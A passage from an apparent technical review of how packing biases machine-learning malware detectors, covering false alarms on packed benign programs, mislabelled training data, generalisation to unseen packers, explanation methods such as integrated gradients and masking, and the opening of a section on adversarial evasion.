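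More than ten products flagged 564 of the 613 Windows 10 programs that Aghakhani and colleagues packed. Among six products described as using machine learning and only static features, at least five flagged 553 of the programs.

Aghakhani and colleagues then sent these six products a larger sample. They report using 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious files from each packer, although two of the packers had produced fewer than 6,000 benign files. The products flagged 67% to 92% of the benign files as malicious, depending on the product and packer, and missed 9% to 34% of the malware. They conclude that the products detect packing instead of maliciousness.

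For every product and every packer, the detection rate and the false positive rate were within about two percentage points of each other. One product, for example, flagged 81.7% of the malicious files from a particular packer and 81.5% of the benign ones. By the formula above, accuracy was therefore about 50%, so the verdicts contained practically no information about which files were malicious.

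Oddly, however, the rates hardly vary between packers. The products flagged benign files from UPX about as often as those from the researchers' own packer, which no antivirus company could have studied. In 2013 UPX had caused no false positives by the ten-product standard, and the four antivirus products that Fleshman and colleagues tested flagged between 0.7% and 6.6% of benign UPX files. Those four were not mainly based on machine learning, which may explain some of the difference. Double packing may also contribute, since most of the benign lab files were already packed before the experiment. But the products also flagged most of the Windows 10 programs, which came straight from a fresh installation.

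### How false alarms become training labels

Such false alarms can turn into wrong labels in training data. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines*, surveyed 115 academic papers that use VirusTotal. They note that antivirus products often disagree, so researchers have devised various ways to combine their verdicts. Combining verdicts helps when products make unrelated mistakes, but not when most of them make the same mistake, as they do with some packed software.

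Suppose a researcher labels a file as malicious if more than ten products flag it. The collection includes 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign programs, all from the same packer, and the products react to the benign ones as they did to the packed Windows 10 programs. About 920 of these then enter the dataset as malware and 80 as benign. Two detectors would score as follows:

| Detector | Accuracy by the researcher's labels | True accuracy |
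|---|---|---|
| Flags every file from this packer | 96% | 50% |
| Makes no mistakes | 54% | 100% |

The useless detector scores higher than the perfect one on these labels, because the perfect detector's 920 correct decisions on benign files are counted as missed malware. The test results would not reveal the error. A model trained on these labels would also learn to flag the packer, and if it were then added to VirusTotal, its verdicts would help mislabel the next dataset. Aghakhani and colleagues describe this as an endless loop.

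The damage from false alarms on harmless packed programs depends on the labelling rule. Anderson and Roth labelled a file malicious if more than 40 antivirus products detected it and benign if none did, so a harmless packed program that 12 products flag is left out of the dataset. This keeps the labels fairly clean, but it removes the programs from which a model could learn that packing does not prove malice. Joyce and colleagues also require zero detections for a benign label, but their threshold for malware is lower, so the same program would probably enter their dataset as malicious. However, they check the verdicts again at least 90 days after a file first appears, which gives antivirus companies time to correct false alarms.

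Wrong labels can also do serious harm in other areas of security, and in one experiment in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) they lowered a model's F1 score from 0.95 to 0.73. The same paper finds that existing methods for reducing label noise can work well enough in practice. But packing is a difficult case for these methods because the wrong labels all err in the same direction and match the pattern the model already tends to learn.

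Aghakhani and colleagues reduced this risk by using a sandbox that observes what programs do, but did not eliminate it. They kept a file only if a majority of seven antivirus products agreed with the sandbox, so the 4,113 files they discarded probably included some packed benign programs that these products wrongly flag. The false positive rates they measured on wild files may therefore be somewhat too low. Packing adds no further errors of this kind to the labels of the lab files, because each file inherits the label of the program inside it, regardless of how antivirus products classify the packed version.

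## Do deep networks cope with packers they have not seen?

Deep networks do well on packers that were in their training data, but their results on other packers are unpredictable, and a network may catch nearly all of the malware or none of it. Aghakhani and colleagues found that MalConv did barely better than guessing on packers withheld from training. They trained it on relatively few files, however, which left open whether a deep network with more data would do better.

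In a broader test, Gibert and colleagues ran programs from the BODMAS collection through eight packing and obfuscation tools and tested five models: three image networks, MalConv and a LightGBM model. Because they packed the files themselves, they knew what was inside each one and could compare verdicts before and after packing. BODMAS has about 59,000 files in which Detect It Easy found no packing. That is more data than MalConv had in the earlier test, but still far less than MalConv's designers used. The paper reports true negative rates, which are converted to false positive rates below.

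### Training on unpacked files only

When Gibert and colleagues trained MalConv only on unpacked files, it detected 98.7% of unpacked malware and flagged 1.0% of unpacked benign programs. On files processed with the eight tools, its detection rate ranged from 36% to 99% and its false positive rate from 0.3% to 98%.

A detector at the top of both ranges would be right only 50.5% of the time if malicious and benign files were equally common.

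A simplified detector shows how packing can cause errors in both directions. Suppose it adds up the evidence in a file and flags the file if the total is above zero:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a trait of the file, each w is the weight the detector learned for that trait, and b is a fixed starting value. Suppose unpacked malware typically scores +3 and unpacked benign software −3. A packer erases two-thirds of the evidence, so the scores shrink to +1 and −1, and the detector still classifies both correctly. But the packer also adds a restoring routine that is nearly the same in every file it produces. If the detector adds 4 to the score for that routine, the scores become +5 and +3, and it flags both. If it subtracts 4, the scores become −3 and −5, and it flags neither.

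If a network was trained without files from the packer, it has not learned the right weight for the routine, so the size and direction of the shift are accidental. If the training data includes both malicious and benign files from that packer, the network can learn to ignore the routine and rely on the remaining evidence. Real networks are much more complicated than a sum, but the same reasoning applies to them.

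Packing hurt family classification more than detection. The models identified the right family for 73% to 91% of unpacked malware, but for less than 33% once it was packed, except when the packing tool barely altered the file. Low family accuracy is a clearer sign than the detection results that the models could no longer recognize the program inside. A detector can catch all the malware by flagging every file, but assigning every file to the same family gives the wrong answer for most of them.

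The image networks seem to have coped worst, according to the summary of Gibert and colleagues' results in *Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rietveldt, 2026). One likely reason is that shrinking an image blurs whatever the packer left readable. In encrypted data, byte values are spread evenly from 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of about 74. If each pixel in the smaller image averages 20 such bytes, the standard deviation falls to about 17 and the encrypted region becomes a nearly even grey. A function name that survived packing may take up 15 bytes, which is less than one pixel. MalConv reads the original bytes, so it can still find the name.

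### A known packer and a withheld one

Gibert and colleagues also compared networks that had trained on a packer with networks that had not. Their results for MalConv on files packed with UPX appear below, next to those of Fleshman and colleagues, who trained on about two million files without controlling for packing:

| Training data for MalConv | Packed malware detected | Packed benign files flagged |
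|---|---|---|
| Includes UPX files (Gibert and colleagues) | 96.9% | 0.9% |
| UPX withheld (Gibert and colleagues) | 88.3% | 5.0% |
| About two million files, packing not controlled (Fleshman and colleagues) | 92.2% | 31.9% |

When the training data included files packed with UPX, packing did little harm. The false positive rate was about the same as on unpacked files, and the share of malware missed rose only from 1.3% to 3.1%. The random forests of Aghakhani and colleagues did worse with every packer, even when they were trained and tested on files from the same one. A deep network can therefore learn to classify packed programs, at least when the packer is as simple as UPX.

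The network trained without UPX files missed nearly four times as much malware as the one trained with them, and it flagged 5% of harmless UPX files instead of 0.9%. It still did far better than guessing, probably partly because UPX leaves some of the import list readable.

The network in the last row of the table is not directly comparable with the others because it had a looser threshold and already flagged 9.3% of benign files before packing. Its false alarms still more than tripled after packing, although it had trained on far more files than BODMAS contains. The amount of training data evidently matters less than whether it includes packed benign programs.

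UPX was among the easier cases. Across all the withheld tools, detection rates ranged from 0%, where the detector missed every packed malicious file, to 97%. The random forests in the earlier withheld-packer tests mostly raised false alarms instead, because they relied on signs of benign software that some packers removed. A detector that relies more on signs of malware would miss malicious files when a packer removed those signs. Whether an unfamiliar packer causes false alarms or missed malware therefore depends on both the packer and what the detector learned from other files.

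The marks that the tools leave in files were easy to learn. Gibert and colleagues trained models to identify the tool that had produced each file, and the models were right more than 97% of the time. Qaiser and colleagues found a similar gap in a single network that judged from a picture of each file whether it was packed and whether it was malicious. Its AUC was 0.995 for packing and 0.926 for malware. Packing leaves a clearer trace in a file than malicious code does, which helps explain why packing bias arises so easily.

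Some packers are similar enough that a network can apply what it learned from one to another. Rietveldt found that family classifiers transferred between packers that preserve a file's layout but failed on those that change it.

### Adding packed benign software

The obvious remedy for false alarms on packed benign software is to train on more of it. Kalapala and Zhang (2026), in *Packing Induced Bias in Deep Learning Malware Classifiers*, tried this with a convolutional network that classifies Windows programs represented as images. They increased the amount of packed benign software in the training data in steps and measured how well the network distinguished it from packed malware.

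The false positive rate fell at first, but then the results became unstable, which Kalapala and Zhang attribute to traces of packing coming to dominate what the network had learned. The random forests of Aghakhani and colleagues did better with the same treatment. Those models could use header fields and imports, which often survive packing. An image contains these too, but only as a few pixels among thousands, so the network may have had little to use except the texture of the packed data.

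When the false positive rate goes up and down as packed benign files are added to the training set, a product developer can't rely on adding more of them to reach an acceptable rate. A good result at one setting may also not last when the developer retrains on next month's files.

In a second experiment, Kalapala and Zhang tested the network on packers it had not seen. It performed well only on packers from its training data. On the others, its performance dropped sharply, to a level Rietveldt describes as near-random. This agrees with the earlier MalConv result on withheld packers, though the two networks are of different types.

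### Tests with better results

A few studies report that image networks handle unfamiliar packers well. *A Method for Packed (and Unpacked) Malware Detection* gives the best figures for malware detection itself. Its networks were trained on unpacked malware and trusted programs, then tested on malware packed with three packers absent from training. The dataset had 1,000 trusted programs, 1,000 unpacked malware samples and 1,000 malware samples packed with each packer.

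Ten networks went through training. Four of them ended up at about 50% accuracy on the validation files, no better than guessing, and a fifth reached 87.9%. The other five went on to the test:

| Network | Accuracy with unpacked malware | Accuracy with packed malware, three packers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CNN | 92.1% | 95.4–96.0% |
| MobileNet | 94.9% | 97.3–97.4% |
| DenseNet | 94.7% | 96.6–96.8% |
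| ResNet50 | 92.0% | 95.0–95.2% |
| Inception | 94.1% | 94.6–95.2% |

(In its section on related work, the paper puts its own accuracy above 98% in most cases, but only the training files produced figures that high.)

Every network did better on packed malware than on unpacked, with all three packers. The paper suggests that the packed datasets were larger or more complex, which helped the models learn. That can't be right, because the packed files were not in the training data, and each packed set was the same size as the unpacked one.

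The more likely explanation is that the trusted programs were never packed. A network that treats dense, noisy images as malicious would then become more accurate after packing, because it would catch more malware and make no extra mistakes on the trusted programs. MobileNet's accuracy rose by about 2.5 percentage points. If the test had equal numbers of malicious and trusted files, and the trusted files were the same each time, its detection rate must have risen by about five points. The same network might flag most packed benign software, and an experiment with no packed benign programs could not have revealed this.

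The test was also easier than it sounds because the packed files were made from the same malware collection that supplied the training data, so they probably included packed copies of programs the networks had already seen. One of the three packers is a tool for Linux and other Unix-like systems, although the malware was for Windows. The paper does not report checking that the packed files still ran.

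Alkhateeb and colleagues tried harder to imitate a real attacker. To test their networks on an unknown packer, they used a modified version of a crypter popular with criminals, and the modifications resembled the small changes malware authors make to avoid signatures. This is realistic, since many custom packers are adapted from existing ones. But the networks were classifying files as packed or not packed, and every file in this test had been through the crypter, so a network that labelled every file "packed" would have scored 100%.

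### An earlier test on connected devices

Abusnaina, Anwar and colleagues (2021) showed in *ML-based IoT Malware Detection Under Adversarial Settings* that including packed benign software can completely change the results for connected devices. Malware for these devices usually comes as Linux programs, which have a different file format from Windows ones. The researchers collected 3,000 malicious programs from three families and compiled 2,295 benign ones from source code on GitHub.

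They described each program in nine ways, including a picture, a list of text strings and a control-flow graph, which maps the possible paths through the code. They trained three models on each description: a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum much like the simplified detector above. For eight of the nine descriptions, at least one model was right about 99% of the time or more. They then packed the test files with a common free packer.

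All nine neural networks flagged more than 93% of the packed benign programs. Three of these had flagged nearly all benign programs even before packing, so they were useless from the start, but the other six had been accurate. The table shows one of those six, another that used byte counts, and the three models with the fewest missed files among those that avoided false alarms, or in one case the most:

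| Description of the program | Model | Benign flagged, before → after packing | Malware detected, before → after packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Neural network | 0% → 93.7% | 100% → 100% |
| Byte counts in the code | Neural network | 3.5% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Byte counts in the code | Logistic regression | 2.0% → 2.4% | 99.7% → 86.2% |
| Measurements of the control-flow graph | Random forest | 0.5% → 0.4% | 99.0% → 88.8% |
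| Sections | Logistic regression | 0% → 0% | 100% → 34.7% |

The image network had come to flag almost everything, including every malicious file, so it would have looked perfectly robust in a test without packed benign software. Abusnaina and colleagues conclude that most of their models treat packing itself as malicious. Their choice of files may have encouraged this, since the benign programs came straight from a compiler, while malware writers had probably packed some of the samples from public collections.

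Given the same byte counts, a neural network flagged every packed benign program, while a logistic regression raised few false alarms but missed 13.8% of the malware. So the outcome depends on the model as well as on what the packer leaves behind. Abusnaina and colleagues rate the logistic regression as their most robust detector, though it is one of the simplest, so a deeper network is not necessarily more robust. However, the test covered only three malware families and one packer, so the ranking might not hold for others.

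The researchers also sent the files to 64 commercial products on VirusTotal. These mostly made the opposite error, with many missing malware once it was packed. Of the 15 products with detailed results, only two flagged any packed benign programs, about 14% in each case, and one returned no verdicts on them. Of seven products whose makers advertise AI or machine learning, two detected over 98% of the malware before packing but only about a third afterward, while three still detected more than 94%. One of the seven detected none even before packing.

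Aghakhani and colleagues saw nearly the reverse on Windows, where products based on machine learning flagged most packed benign files. The products may rely more on signatures for Linux programs, since a signature that no longer matches causes missed malware, not false alarms. The comparison is rough because Abusnaina and colleagues could judge which products use AI only from the companies' websites.

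### Would more varied training data solve the problem?

Defenders of learned detectors can reply that these failures come from a shortage of training data. If a network does well on packers it has seen, a company should collect files from as many packers as possible. The UPX results support this: adding UPX-packed files to the training data cut MalConv's false positive rate on such files from 5.0% to 0.9%. Antivirus companies receive enormous numbers of files and can pack benign programs themselves, so they could cover many more packers than these experiments did.

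How much this helps depends on who chooses the packer. Let k be the share of malware that uses packers in the training data, Dₖ the detection rate on that share and Dᵤ the rate on the rest. The overall detection rate is

D = kDₖ + (1 − k)Dᵤ

Suppose 80% of malware uses known packers and the detector catches 96.9% of it. If it catches 88.3% of the rest, as MalConv did with UPX withheld, the overall rate is 95.2%. If it catches none of the rest, as happened in the worst withheld-packer test, the overall rate is 77.5%. Adding packers to the training data raises k, the share of malware that uses known packers, and so improves both overall rates. But if a malware writer builds a new packer, or modifies an old one enough, k is zero for that writer's malware and the detection rate is Dᵤ, the rate for unknown packers, however many packers the company has collected.

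Training on many packers would fully solve the problem only if it also raised Dᵤ, by teaching the network to ignore packing in general. Experiments so far show little sign of this, but each used eight or nine packers. Malware in the wild uses many more, and a network trained on dozens might generalise better. Even that network could not classify files from a packer that leaves no useful information in them.

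More varied training data can also do harm. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) compared two training sets for detectors that use EMBER's features. One combined EMBER and BODMAS. The other added ERMDS, a dataset designed to challenge detectors with malware obfuscated in its source code, in the finished program or by a packer. The models were boosted decision trees, not deep networks.

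Both mixtures gave AUC and F1 scores in the high 90s on held-out files from the same collections, according to Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026). The detectors also did well on TRITIUM, a set of threats collected from working computer systems in roughly the same period. Results varied more on INFERNO, which contains custom tools like those security teams use to simulate attacks. Performance fell most on SOREL-20M, a very large collection that spans several years.

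Models trained without ERMDS did badly on its files. Adding ERMDS to the training data fixed much of that but made the models worse on SOREL-20M. According to Help Net Security, the researchers' explanation is that obfuscated samples make the measurements within each class more varied, which narrows the gap between malicious and benign files. A detector trained on them can then classify ordinary programs with less confidence.

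This does not prove that adding packed files always hurts detection. ERMDS mixes several kinds of obfuscation, and *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* points to a mismatch between it and the other collections, so some of the harm could come from how its files were gathered. A larger model might also be able to learn both ordinary and obfuscated files. The researchers plan to test deep networks next. For now, a company that adds obfuscated files to its training data should check the detector on both ordinary and obfuscated files.

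Qaiser and colleagues trained their image networks on 140,000 files, far more than the other image tests in this section used. Packing was about equally common among the malicious and benign files, so treating it as a sign of malware would have done little to improve the networks' accuracy during training.

Yet their network missed more than half of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Two standard convolutional networks trained on the same files, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3, did slightly worse, catching 42.0% and 40.1%. The random split would have put files from the same packers in both the training and test data, so unfamiliar packers can't account for most of the missed malware. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels may not keep enough of a packed program to classify it, in which case training on more packers would not help much.

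## Which parts of the file drive the verdict?

Accuracy figures show when a detector fails, but not what evidence it used. Researchers who examine learned detectors often find them relying on headers, digital certificates, text strings and whatever a packer left unchanged. These findings are uncertain because explanation methods often disagree, and an analyst still has to decide whether a given trait reflects what the program does.

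### Surrogates, heat maps and masking

One approach is to train a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate the detector, and then study the surrogate. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced TRUSTEE, a tool that builds decision trees as surrogates. It collects the detector's verdicts on the training files and fits a tree to a random sample of them. It then finds files on which the tree and the detector disagree, adds them to the data and fits another tree. After several rounds it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, a measure of how closely the tree's verdicts match the detector's, and cuts it down to the branches that classify the most files. It repeats this process and picks the tree that agrees best with the others.

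A faithful tree can expose a shortcut, and Jacobs and colleagues regard a single shortcut as enough to show that a model can't be trusted. But finding no shortcut doesn't show that the model can be trusted. The tree may also reach the same verdicts as the detector for different reasons. If nearly every signed program also carries a version number, the tree may use the version number while the detector uses the signature.

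A heat map scores each part of one file by its influence on the verdict. A common method, integrated gradients, starts from a blank input x′ and moves in small steps to the real file x, adding up how strongly the detector's output f responds to each part i along the way:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the blank input to 1 at the real file.

Masking is a more direct test, in which researchers overwrite part of the file and check whether the verdict changes. If it does, the overwriting caused the change, which a surrogate or a heat map alone can't establish. But the choice of replacement bytes can affect the result, because random noise resembles packed data and zeros resemble padding. Masking one part at a time also misses evidence that appears in two places.

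A small example shows how the last two methods can differ. Suppose a file has two traits, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. One detector computes x₁x₂ and flags a file only if it has both traits, while another computes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and flags a file if it has either.

| The detector needs | Heat-map scores of the two traits | Output after masking one trait |
|---|---|---|
| Both traits | 0.5 and 0.5 | Falls from 1 to 0 |
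| Either trait | 0.5 and 0.5 | Stays at 1 |

The two detectors have identical heat maps although they follow different rules. Masking can distinguish them, but anyone who masked only one trait at a time might conclude that the second detector uses neither trait.

Heat-map methods also disagree with each other. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, applied six explanation methods to four security systems, three of which detect malicious apps or documents. The top-ranked features differed considerably between methods, and one method gave different explanations for the same file when run twice. To test the explanations, the researchers removed the top-ranked features and measured how fast the system's score fell. Integrated gradients did best overall. On a network that reads the code of Android apps, it was one of only two methods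 whose top-ranked instructions substantially affected the verdict.

### What raw-byte networks respond to

When Raff and colleagues introduced MalConv, they included a simple analysis of which parts of a file drove its verdicts. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response, so they could trace that response to the window of the file that produced it and see whether it counted towards a malicious or a benign verdict. Of these windows, 58% to 61% were in the PE header, 13% to 15% in code sections and about 13% in resources. The researchers saw this as progress, because earlier models based on short byte sequences had drawn almost all their information from the header.

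They also found that windows in UPX1, a section created by the packer UPX, counted towards "malicious" 697 times and towards "benign" 596 times. They thought this meant MalConv may not have learned to treat packing as a sign of malware, and hoped that better tools would confirm it. A later packing test by Fleshman and colleagues suggested otherwise, because MalConv flagged far more benign files once they were packed. The counts do not show how far each window moved the score, so MalConv could have a strong bias against packed files even though the counts are fairly even.

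A newer measurement gives a different picture of the same network. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, applied integrated gradients to MalConv and to a deeper raw-byte network, using 210 malicious and 210 benign programs:

| Network | Files | Code section | Unused bytes between sections | MS-DOS header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
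| MalConv | Benign | 54% | 26% | 5% |
| MalConv | Malicious | 51% | 9% | 7% |
| Deeper network | Benign | 48% | 41% | 2% |
| Deeper network | Malicious | 55% | 11% | 3% |

The unused bytes are gaps that a compiler leaves so that sections start at the right positions. They do nothing when the program runs, yet they accounted for a quarter of the influence on MalConv's verdicts for benign files.

For MalConv, the three regions leave 16% of the influence unaccounted for in benign files and 33% in malicious ones, so the PE header contributed at most that much, far less than the 58% to 61% in the older analysis. But the two studies used different files, and one counted windows while the other added up squared gradients. Perasso and colleagues also point out that longer sections contribute more to the total. They treated the first executable section as the code, but in a packed file that section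 may hold compressed data or the packer's own routine, so the half of the influence attributed to "code" didn't necessarily come from the program's instructions.

Work on the deeper type of network suggests that instructions matter less than the table implies. Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, trained such networks on up to 15.6 million files and examined their verdicts on six files from well-known ransomware attacks. Filters in the first convolutional layer responded to names of imported functions and to short instruction sequences. When they traced the final score back to the bytes, the instruction sequences no longer appeared. The strongest evidence included a checksum set to zero, a missing entry for a digital certificate, import names, and text next to the Rich header (a sign that the developer used Microsoft's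 linker). Experts often choose the same traits when they design features by hand.

### What remains when packing stops being useful

In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang studied what a detector learns as its training data includes more packed benign software. They used the wild dataset of Aghakhani and colleagues and trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data that selects a few features at each step. Each of their six training mixes had 8,792 files, half of them packed malware. The packed share of the benign half ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. They trained five models on each mix, extracted the important features with TRUSTEE, and examined the bytes around those features by hand with help from cybersecurity experts. Every model was more than 90% accurate.

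With no packed benign files, the text string "QQSV" was the top feature in four of the five runs. It occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign programs but in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. The string isn't really text. Its four letters are also the codes for four processor instructions that a common Microsoft compiler produces, and packing hides them. The model had learned to recognise visible compiler output, which only the unpacked half of the data had. (The five runs were not very independent, since the collection contains only 4,396 unpacked benign programs and this mix needed all of them every time.)

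Once the mix included packed benign files, the top features were mostly byte sequences from digital certificates. In the 40% mix, one such sequence occurred in about 63% of benign files and 4% of malware. Certificates remained the main evidence even when every file was packed. Removing one shortcut had made another more useful, and accuracy barely changed. The image network that Kalapala and Zhang tested became unstable under similar treatment, perhaps because shrinking an image destroys details as small as these sequences.

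Mohammed and Zhang judged that 85% to 90% of the important features were packing traces, file metadata or strings, and that less than 10% to 15% reflected malicious behaviour. These percentages depend heavily on how they labelled the features. They counted instruction sequences as behaviour when the dataset listed them as instructions, but they counted QQSV as a compiler trace, although it is also an instruction sequence. For three of the mixes, they list the top three features from every run. Of these 45 features, 13 (29%) are instruction sequences, which account for about 19% of the listed importance. The overall estimate could still be right, because it covers more features and all six mixes, but the leading features look less one-sided than that estimate.

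Instruction sequences don't automatically count as "behaviour" either. A jump followed by two pushes occurs in all sorts of programs and reveals little about what they do. A stricter analyst might put the behavioural share close to zero. Another might object to calling certificates an irrelevant trace, since Joyce and colleagues deliberately added certificate details to the features of EMBER2024.

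The same analysis of XGBoost, a model built from 500 boosted decision trees, also ranked mostly certificate sequences highest. However, for the mix without packed benign files, the published XGBoost results match TabNet's to the third decimal place in all five runs. This looks like a copying error, so only the other five mixes count as evidence from a second model.

The results on EMBER are harder to believe. In one run, a single measurement of byte entropy received all of the importance. In another, the import of GetDC, a routine graphics function, received all of it, and in a third, two features shared it. Mohammed and Zhang conclude that the classifier relies almost entirely on one feature at a time. But a surrogate tree that splits on only one feature must give that feature an importance of 1, however many features the detector uses. XGBoost was more than 95% accurate in these experiments,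 and the import of one graphics function could hardly explain that. More likely, the trees had become too simple to represent the detector. A fidelity score would show how closely each tree matched the detector, but the paper gives none.

### Masking parts of packed files

Rietveldt's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology combined heat maps with masking. It used 19,735 synthetic Windows and Linux programs in 14 classes (12 malware families and two groups of benign programs), with the harmful code removed. About half were packed. Rietveldt trained one ResNet-18 image network on the unpacked files and one on the output of each of eleven packing configurations, then tested every network on every kind of file. All versions of a program stayed on the same side of the train-test split, which avoids a problem that may have affected earlier tests on packers withheld from training.

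When training and test files had the same packing, F1 was at least 0.99 for eight of the configurations. It was between 0.80 and 0.95 for the other three, which all used UPX, and every mistake there involved four Linux botnet families. The table gives average F1 scores when a network faced other kinds of packing:

| Training files | Test: unpacked | Test: code section encrypted | Test: code section compressed | Test: whole layout changed (UPX) |
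|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacked | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Code section encrypted | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Code section compressed | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Whole layout changed (UPX) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

A network that gave every file the same label would score about 0.01, so the network trained on unpacked files had learned nothing that helped it classify UPX files. Transfer was just as poor for two other packers that change the file layout, with no score above 0.21 whether a network was trained on their files and tested on another packer's, or the reverse. Transfer depended on how much of the file stayed in place, not on whether the packer used encryption or compression.

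The simple packers in the middle columns altered only the code section. Some encrypted it with the same key every time and others with a random key. The two networks trained on files encrypted with random keys scored 0.98 and 0.92 on unpacked files, compared with 0.67 and 0.81 for the two trained on files encrypted with fixed keys. Random keys leave no recurring pattern in the encrypted code, so the networks trained on them probably relied more on the parts of the file that packing had not changed.

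The masking results support this explanation. Rietveldt filled either the code section or the data sections with random noise, and compared the result with noise in a randomly chosen area of the same size:

| Files | Code masked | Random area as large as the code | Data masked | Random area as large as the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacked | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Code encrypted, fixed key | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
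| Code encrypted, random key | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Code compressed | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Without the data sections, the score of the network for unpacked files hardly changed, but the random-key networks' scores fell by about a quarter. Those networks relied on the data because they could learn nothing from the code. Masking the code lowered the fixed-key networks' scores somewhat, so they had been using it. Rietveldt describes this as learning the encryption keys. A more modest reading is that the same code encrypted with the same key produces a recurring texture, which a network can recognise without decrypting anything.

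Rietveldt also concludes that the networks rely little on code, because masking a random area of the same size lowered the score more than masking the code did. That comparison is weak, since the code is usually the largest section and a random area that large tends to cover much of the rest of the file. For unpacked files, masking the code still removed a third of the score.

The heat maps showed high attention to the compressed code, yet overwriting that code with noise left F1 at 0.999. This shows that the particular bytes don't matter. The network might still use the presence of a noisy block of a certain size, because compressed data already looks like noise and replacing it with noise barely changes the picture. In that case the heat maps would be correct, although Rietveldt takes the result as evidence that they can't be trusted to show what a network needs.

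Real malware is more varied than this collection, on which the network for unpacked files made no mistakes. In early trials, the networks also concentrated on debugging information, which the team then removed because real malware often lacks it. The thesis presents its results as a challenge to Alkhateeb and colleagues, but those researchers' networks only had to recognise that a file was packed, not identify the malware inside.

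Brosolo and colleagues looked for the same shift in real malware, using two kinds of heat map as well as masking. On ordinary files, their network often relied on the top of the picture, where the header is, and on the bottom. For one family, it relied on an empty area just after the header that is found only in that family. After packing with UPX, the heat maps moved towards the bottom of the picture. UPX copies the overlay, the data after the last section, into the packed file unchanged, so the network seems to have shifted to the one large part that was still recognisable.

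Rietveldt writes that the network maintained its accuracy by shifting its focus, but packing cut its F1 by more than half, so the shift was not enough to identify the malware. Focusing on the parts of a file that survive packing helps only if those parts differ between malware families, and an overlay may contain nothing more distinctive than an installer's data.

### A wrong rule or a fragile one?

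One could defend all these detectors by arguing that their task is to predict whether a file is malicious. If certificates are common in harmless software and rare in malware, a detector should use them, even though a certificate does nothing when the program runs. Doctors and insurers routinely use such correlations.

Whether the defence works depends on how strongly packing correlates with malice in the files a detector will meet. In the BODMAS collection, packing is only 1.2 times as common in malware as in benign files. A detector that treats packing as near-proof of malice will flag legitimate programs even when nobody is attacking it, which harms developers who have good reasons to pack their software. Better training data can correct this mistake.

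The certificate sequence is much stronger evidence. In the 40% mix it was about 15 times as common in benign files as in malware. If both classes are equally common, a file that contains it has a 6% chance of being malicious, so a detector is right to treat it as a sign that the file is benign. But the model checks only whether the bytes are present and does not verify the signature. If half of all malware included the sequence, the chance would rise to 44%, and a detector still using the old rule would let much of that malware through. The rule was sound when the model learned it, but malware writers can change how often the sequence appears in malware.

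Training a detector to avoid such evidence can make it less accurate. Coull and Gardner trained one network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage it from depending on a few clues. It learned more general features, but its F1 on new files was 0.869, compared with 0.919 for the same network without dropout. They suspect that narrow signs of malware are useful much as antivirus signatures are. A company that gave them up would catch less of today's malware in exchange for protection against changes that attackers might make.

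A reasonable compromise is to trust a trait according to how hard it is for a malware writer to change. Unused bytes between sections and a zero checksum are very easy to alter. Imports and instructions are harder because the program needs them to work, although a packer can hide both. By this standard, packing traces are poor evidence of malice, though good evidence of which packer someone used. *XAI for Detecting Packer Signatures*, a thesis on that narrower task, reports a raw-byte network that identified the correct packer family for 96.5% of files. It also describes causal checks on the regions its explanations highlighted. An antivirus product can use the packer family to choose an unpacking routine, then classify the program after unpacking it.

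## What happens when a file is changed on purpose to mislead the detector?

Detectors that withstand random edits can still fail badly when an attacker chooses edits to fool that particular detector. In tests of such attacks, image-based detectors and most raw-byte networks have done poorly, and feature-based detectors have done better. Researchers have tried two main defences. One is to train the detector on altered malware, which works well against the attacks used in training but less well against others. The other is to prove that no change below a certain size can alter the verdict, but the best-studied proof covers changes of only about a hundred bytes, and packing or section reordering alters far more than that.

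### Why surviving blind changes is not enough

A change made without knowing its effect may raise or lower a detector's score. Suppose someone makes 100 small edits to a file, and each moves the score by one point in an unpredictable direction. Most of the edits cancel out, so the score typically ends up about 10 points (the square root of 100) from where it started. Against the same detector, an attacker who can tell which edits of this kind lower the score can make 100 of those and lower it by 100 points.

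In one set of tests, attackers evaded detection far more often when they had full access to the detector. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) tested MalConv on malware in which an attacker had moved blocks of code. When the attacker could only submit files and see their scores, 10.9% of the malware in one collection evaded detection, compared with 94.1% when the attacker had full access to MalConv. On a second collection, the figures were 0.8% and 73.8%. Both attackers had feedback from the detector, which a blind attacker would not have.

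Small, carefully chosen changes also test something different from packing. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) calls packing a very intrusive way to hide malicious content from a static detector. It studies the worst case, where very small changes are optimised against a particular detector to see if they can break detection while leaving almost the whole program visible. Packing may remove the evidence a detector needs, but a small change leaves most of it in place, so a detector that then misses the malware has given more weight to something else.

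Results on one test therefore don't predict results on the other. A detector that flags every packed file catches all packed malware, even if small changes easily fool it. A detector that no small change could fool still couldn't read an encrypted program.

### How evasion depends on the attacker and the detector

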